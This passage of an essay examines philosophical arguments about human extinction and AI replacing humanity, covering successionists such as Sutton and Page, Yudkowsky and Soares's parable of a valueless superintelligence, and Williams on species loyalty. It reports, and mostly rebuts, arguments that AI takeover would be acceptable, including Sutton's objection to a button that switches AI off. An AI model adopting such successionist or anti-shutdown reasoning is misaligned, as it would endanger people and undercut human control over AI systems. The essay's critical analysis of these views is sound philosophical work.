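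How humanity ended would matter a great deal to May. He rules out nuclear war because it would kill animals too. He also thinks that asking living people to give up their lives would cause great suffering, whereas choosing not to create new people would not. In his Lit Hub essay, he describes driving through the mountains of North Carolina and feeling at peace because the leaves would still turn every autumn after his death. He contrasts those mountains with land cleared and paved for roads, parking lots and houses. An AI that covered the planet with power plants would cover the mountains too, so May has good reason to oppose that kind of takeover.

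### AI as humanity's successor

The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, who argues that radical environmentalists and transhumanists both expect humanity to disappear and believe that it should. He thinks they reach this conclusion from opposite directions, since radical environmentalists want to protect nature from technology and transhumanists want to use technology to rebuild human nature.

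People who want to prevent human extinction may not mean the same thing by it. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include an AI that had killed every human being. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, copied from scans of human brains, and expects many of us to see this as very different from ordinary extinction. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even though one is trying to build the future that the other fears.

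Successionists welcome the idea that AI could replace humanity, without necessarily blaming humanity for anything. David A. Price calls some of them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore summarises in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The most eminent is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped develop reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards. Sutton compares creating AI to having a child, and asks whether parents would want a button that turned the child off if it did wrong. He sees nothing sacred in humanity or its biological form, and thinks it would be acceptable for humans to give way if they were really holding the universe back.

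Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that digital life was the next step in "cosmic evolution". When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who criticises this way of thinking, says that the few people who share it hold very influential positions.

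Sutton's comparison is a reason to treat a conscious AI well. It gives less support to letting AI replace people, because children normally succeed their parents by outliving them, not by killing them. Parents can also be almost certain that a baby will grow up to feel pain and affection, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would feel anything. And a couple who believed that their child would have a one in ten chance of killing everyone on Earth would have a very good reason not to have the child.

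Landymore objects that successionists treat humanity as expendable while giving it a vital cosmic role in producing something greater. This isn't really a contradiction, since humanity could be vital until it has produced its successor and expendable afterward. But Landymore is right to ask why the universe needs anyone to produce something greater.

Yudkowsky and Soares share some of the successionists' hopes. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They object to building it now because they expect current methods to produce an AI whose aims nobody chose. Such an AI might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not aim to fill the universe with happy beings.

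Soares illustrates this with a parable. Some AI engineers reassure each other that their system's values will at least be complex. The system becomes superintelligent, burns humanity and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and tears apart other stars, killing the young alien civilisations around them. It fills galaxy after galaxy with puppets that perform strange dances. The result is complex, because no two performances are alike, but nobody is there to watch and the AI feels nothing. A brilliant and complex mind can thus create a future that contains nothing of value. The parable is also relevant to the worry that future humans might destroy inhabited planets, because this AI destroys far more of them.

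Yudkowsky and Soares add that someone who wants many kinds of minds to flourish shouldn't give absolute power to a mind, human or not, that leaves no room for the others.

Successionists could reply that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about what AI will be like. If it turned out to be wise, happy and kind, a future full of such minds might be better than anything people could achieve. Mogensen mentions a related worry, that people who treat animals so badly may also treat digital minds as mere tools. But a wise and kind AI would have no obvious reason to kill anyone, and the universe has room for both. Successionists who aren't sure what they would be creating could also wait until they knew more, since even a century's delay is short compared with Sagan's ten million years.

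### Whether losing would prove humans unfit

Page pictures a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete for resources and "the best would win". A blunter version is that a species that loses to its own creation was unfit to survive.

Calling humanity unfit can be true as a description without telling us much. Biologists call organisms fit if they are good at surviving and reproducing in a particular environment. The dodo did well on Mauritius until sailors brought rats and pigs, and it became unfit because its environment had changed. If AI systems displaced people, saying that people were unfit for a world with those systems in it would only repeat that they had been displaced.

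"Unfit to survive" becomes a moral claim when it means "unworthy of survival" rather than "unable to survive". Biology doesn't support this change in meaning. A mugger who kills a surgeon hasn't shown that he deserved to live more than she did. If winning proved worth, every successful massacre would be justified. Sutton's observation that most species go extinct doesn't show that human extinction would be acceptable, just as the fact that every person dies doesn't make murder acceptable.

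The argument also gives people no reason to let an AI take over while the outcome is still undecided. If they switched the AI off in time, the same reasoning would imply that the AI had been unfit.

A defender might use "best" to mean something more than able to win, such as wiser or happier. She would then have to show that the AI had these qualities. Winning wouldn't show this, because Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could win a contest for resources without them.

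The fitness argument is appealing partly because of the idea that evolution leads to something better. Bernard Williams rejects this idea in *The Human Prejudice*. He cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought the usual drawing of the evolutionary tree gives a false impression of progress. Williams adds that we can't make sense of the claim that it is simply better for one species to flourish than another. If amazing feats of evolution were the test, insects would have at least as strong a claim as humans.

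### Whether humans may side with humans

Williams thinks nobody could rank species in this way because there is no cosmic point of view to rank them from. In his view, people who feel insignificant when they think about the size of the universe confuse failing a test of cosmic importance with discovering that no such test exists. Human beings matter to human beings, and we don't have to claim anything more when we put them first.

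Peter Singer and other critics call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that when racists had to defend discrimination, they usually didn't think skin colour was reason enough, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. Being human, by contrast, does seem to be reason enough for many things. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent they are.

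He admits that this doesn't prove the preference is morally acceptable. Julian Savulescu objects that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuses for it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they might. That is a fair reading of Williams, but Savulescu is still right that a preference can be both basic and wrong.

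Singer would judge such questions from the standpoint of an impartial observer who gives equal weight to everyone's interests. Williams thinks that taking in all the world's suffering at once would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He means this as an objection to using such an observer, though a pro-extinctionist might welcome the conclusion. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would take in all the happiness as well. Grau doubts that the happiness would much comfort someone in such torment. But feeling overwhelmed is different from weighing things correctly, so an observer who stayed calm could still reach a sound judgement.

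To test loyalty to humanity, Williams imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. Because human independence causes trouble, they plan to painlessly remove some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate and others would resist. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams considers a perfectly intelligible ethical idea, much like loyalty to a culture or a people. He thinks we already rely on it whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. A well-meaning superintelligence that set out to manage human affairs would present people with the same choice.

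Singer answers that he would side with whoever was right, even in the far-fetched case where a fair and well-informed judge decided that only removing humanity could prevent much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could make it rational to resist even if morality required people to give way. Grau complains that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research blog post about imaginary visitors far more advanced than humans, argues that a truly moral civilisation would leave people alone. On this view, we would have to choose sides only if the visitors were malevolent.

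People don't need loyalty to their species to oppose a murderous AI. Someone who thought species irrelevant could still object to the killing of eight billion beings who want to live, just as they would if humans killed eight billion peaceful aliens. Loyalty matters more when the AI is gentle and offers to run the world better in exchange for control of it. If people would rather run their own affairs, even badly, Williams gives them a reason to refuse even if the machine is wiser and kinder than they are. He also thought that there were "many things to loathe about human beings", so people can agree with much of what May and Svoboda say about humanity and still side with humanity.
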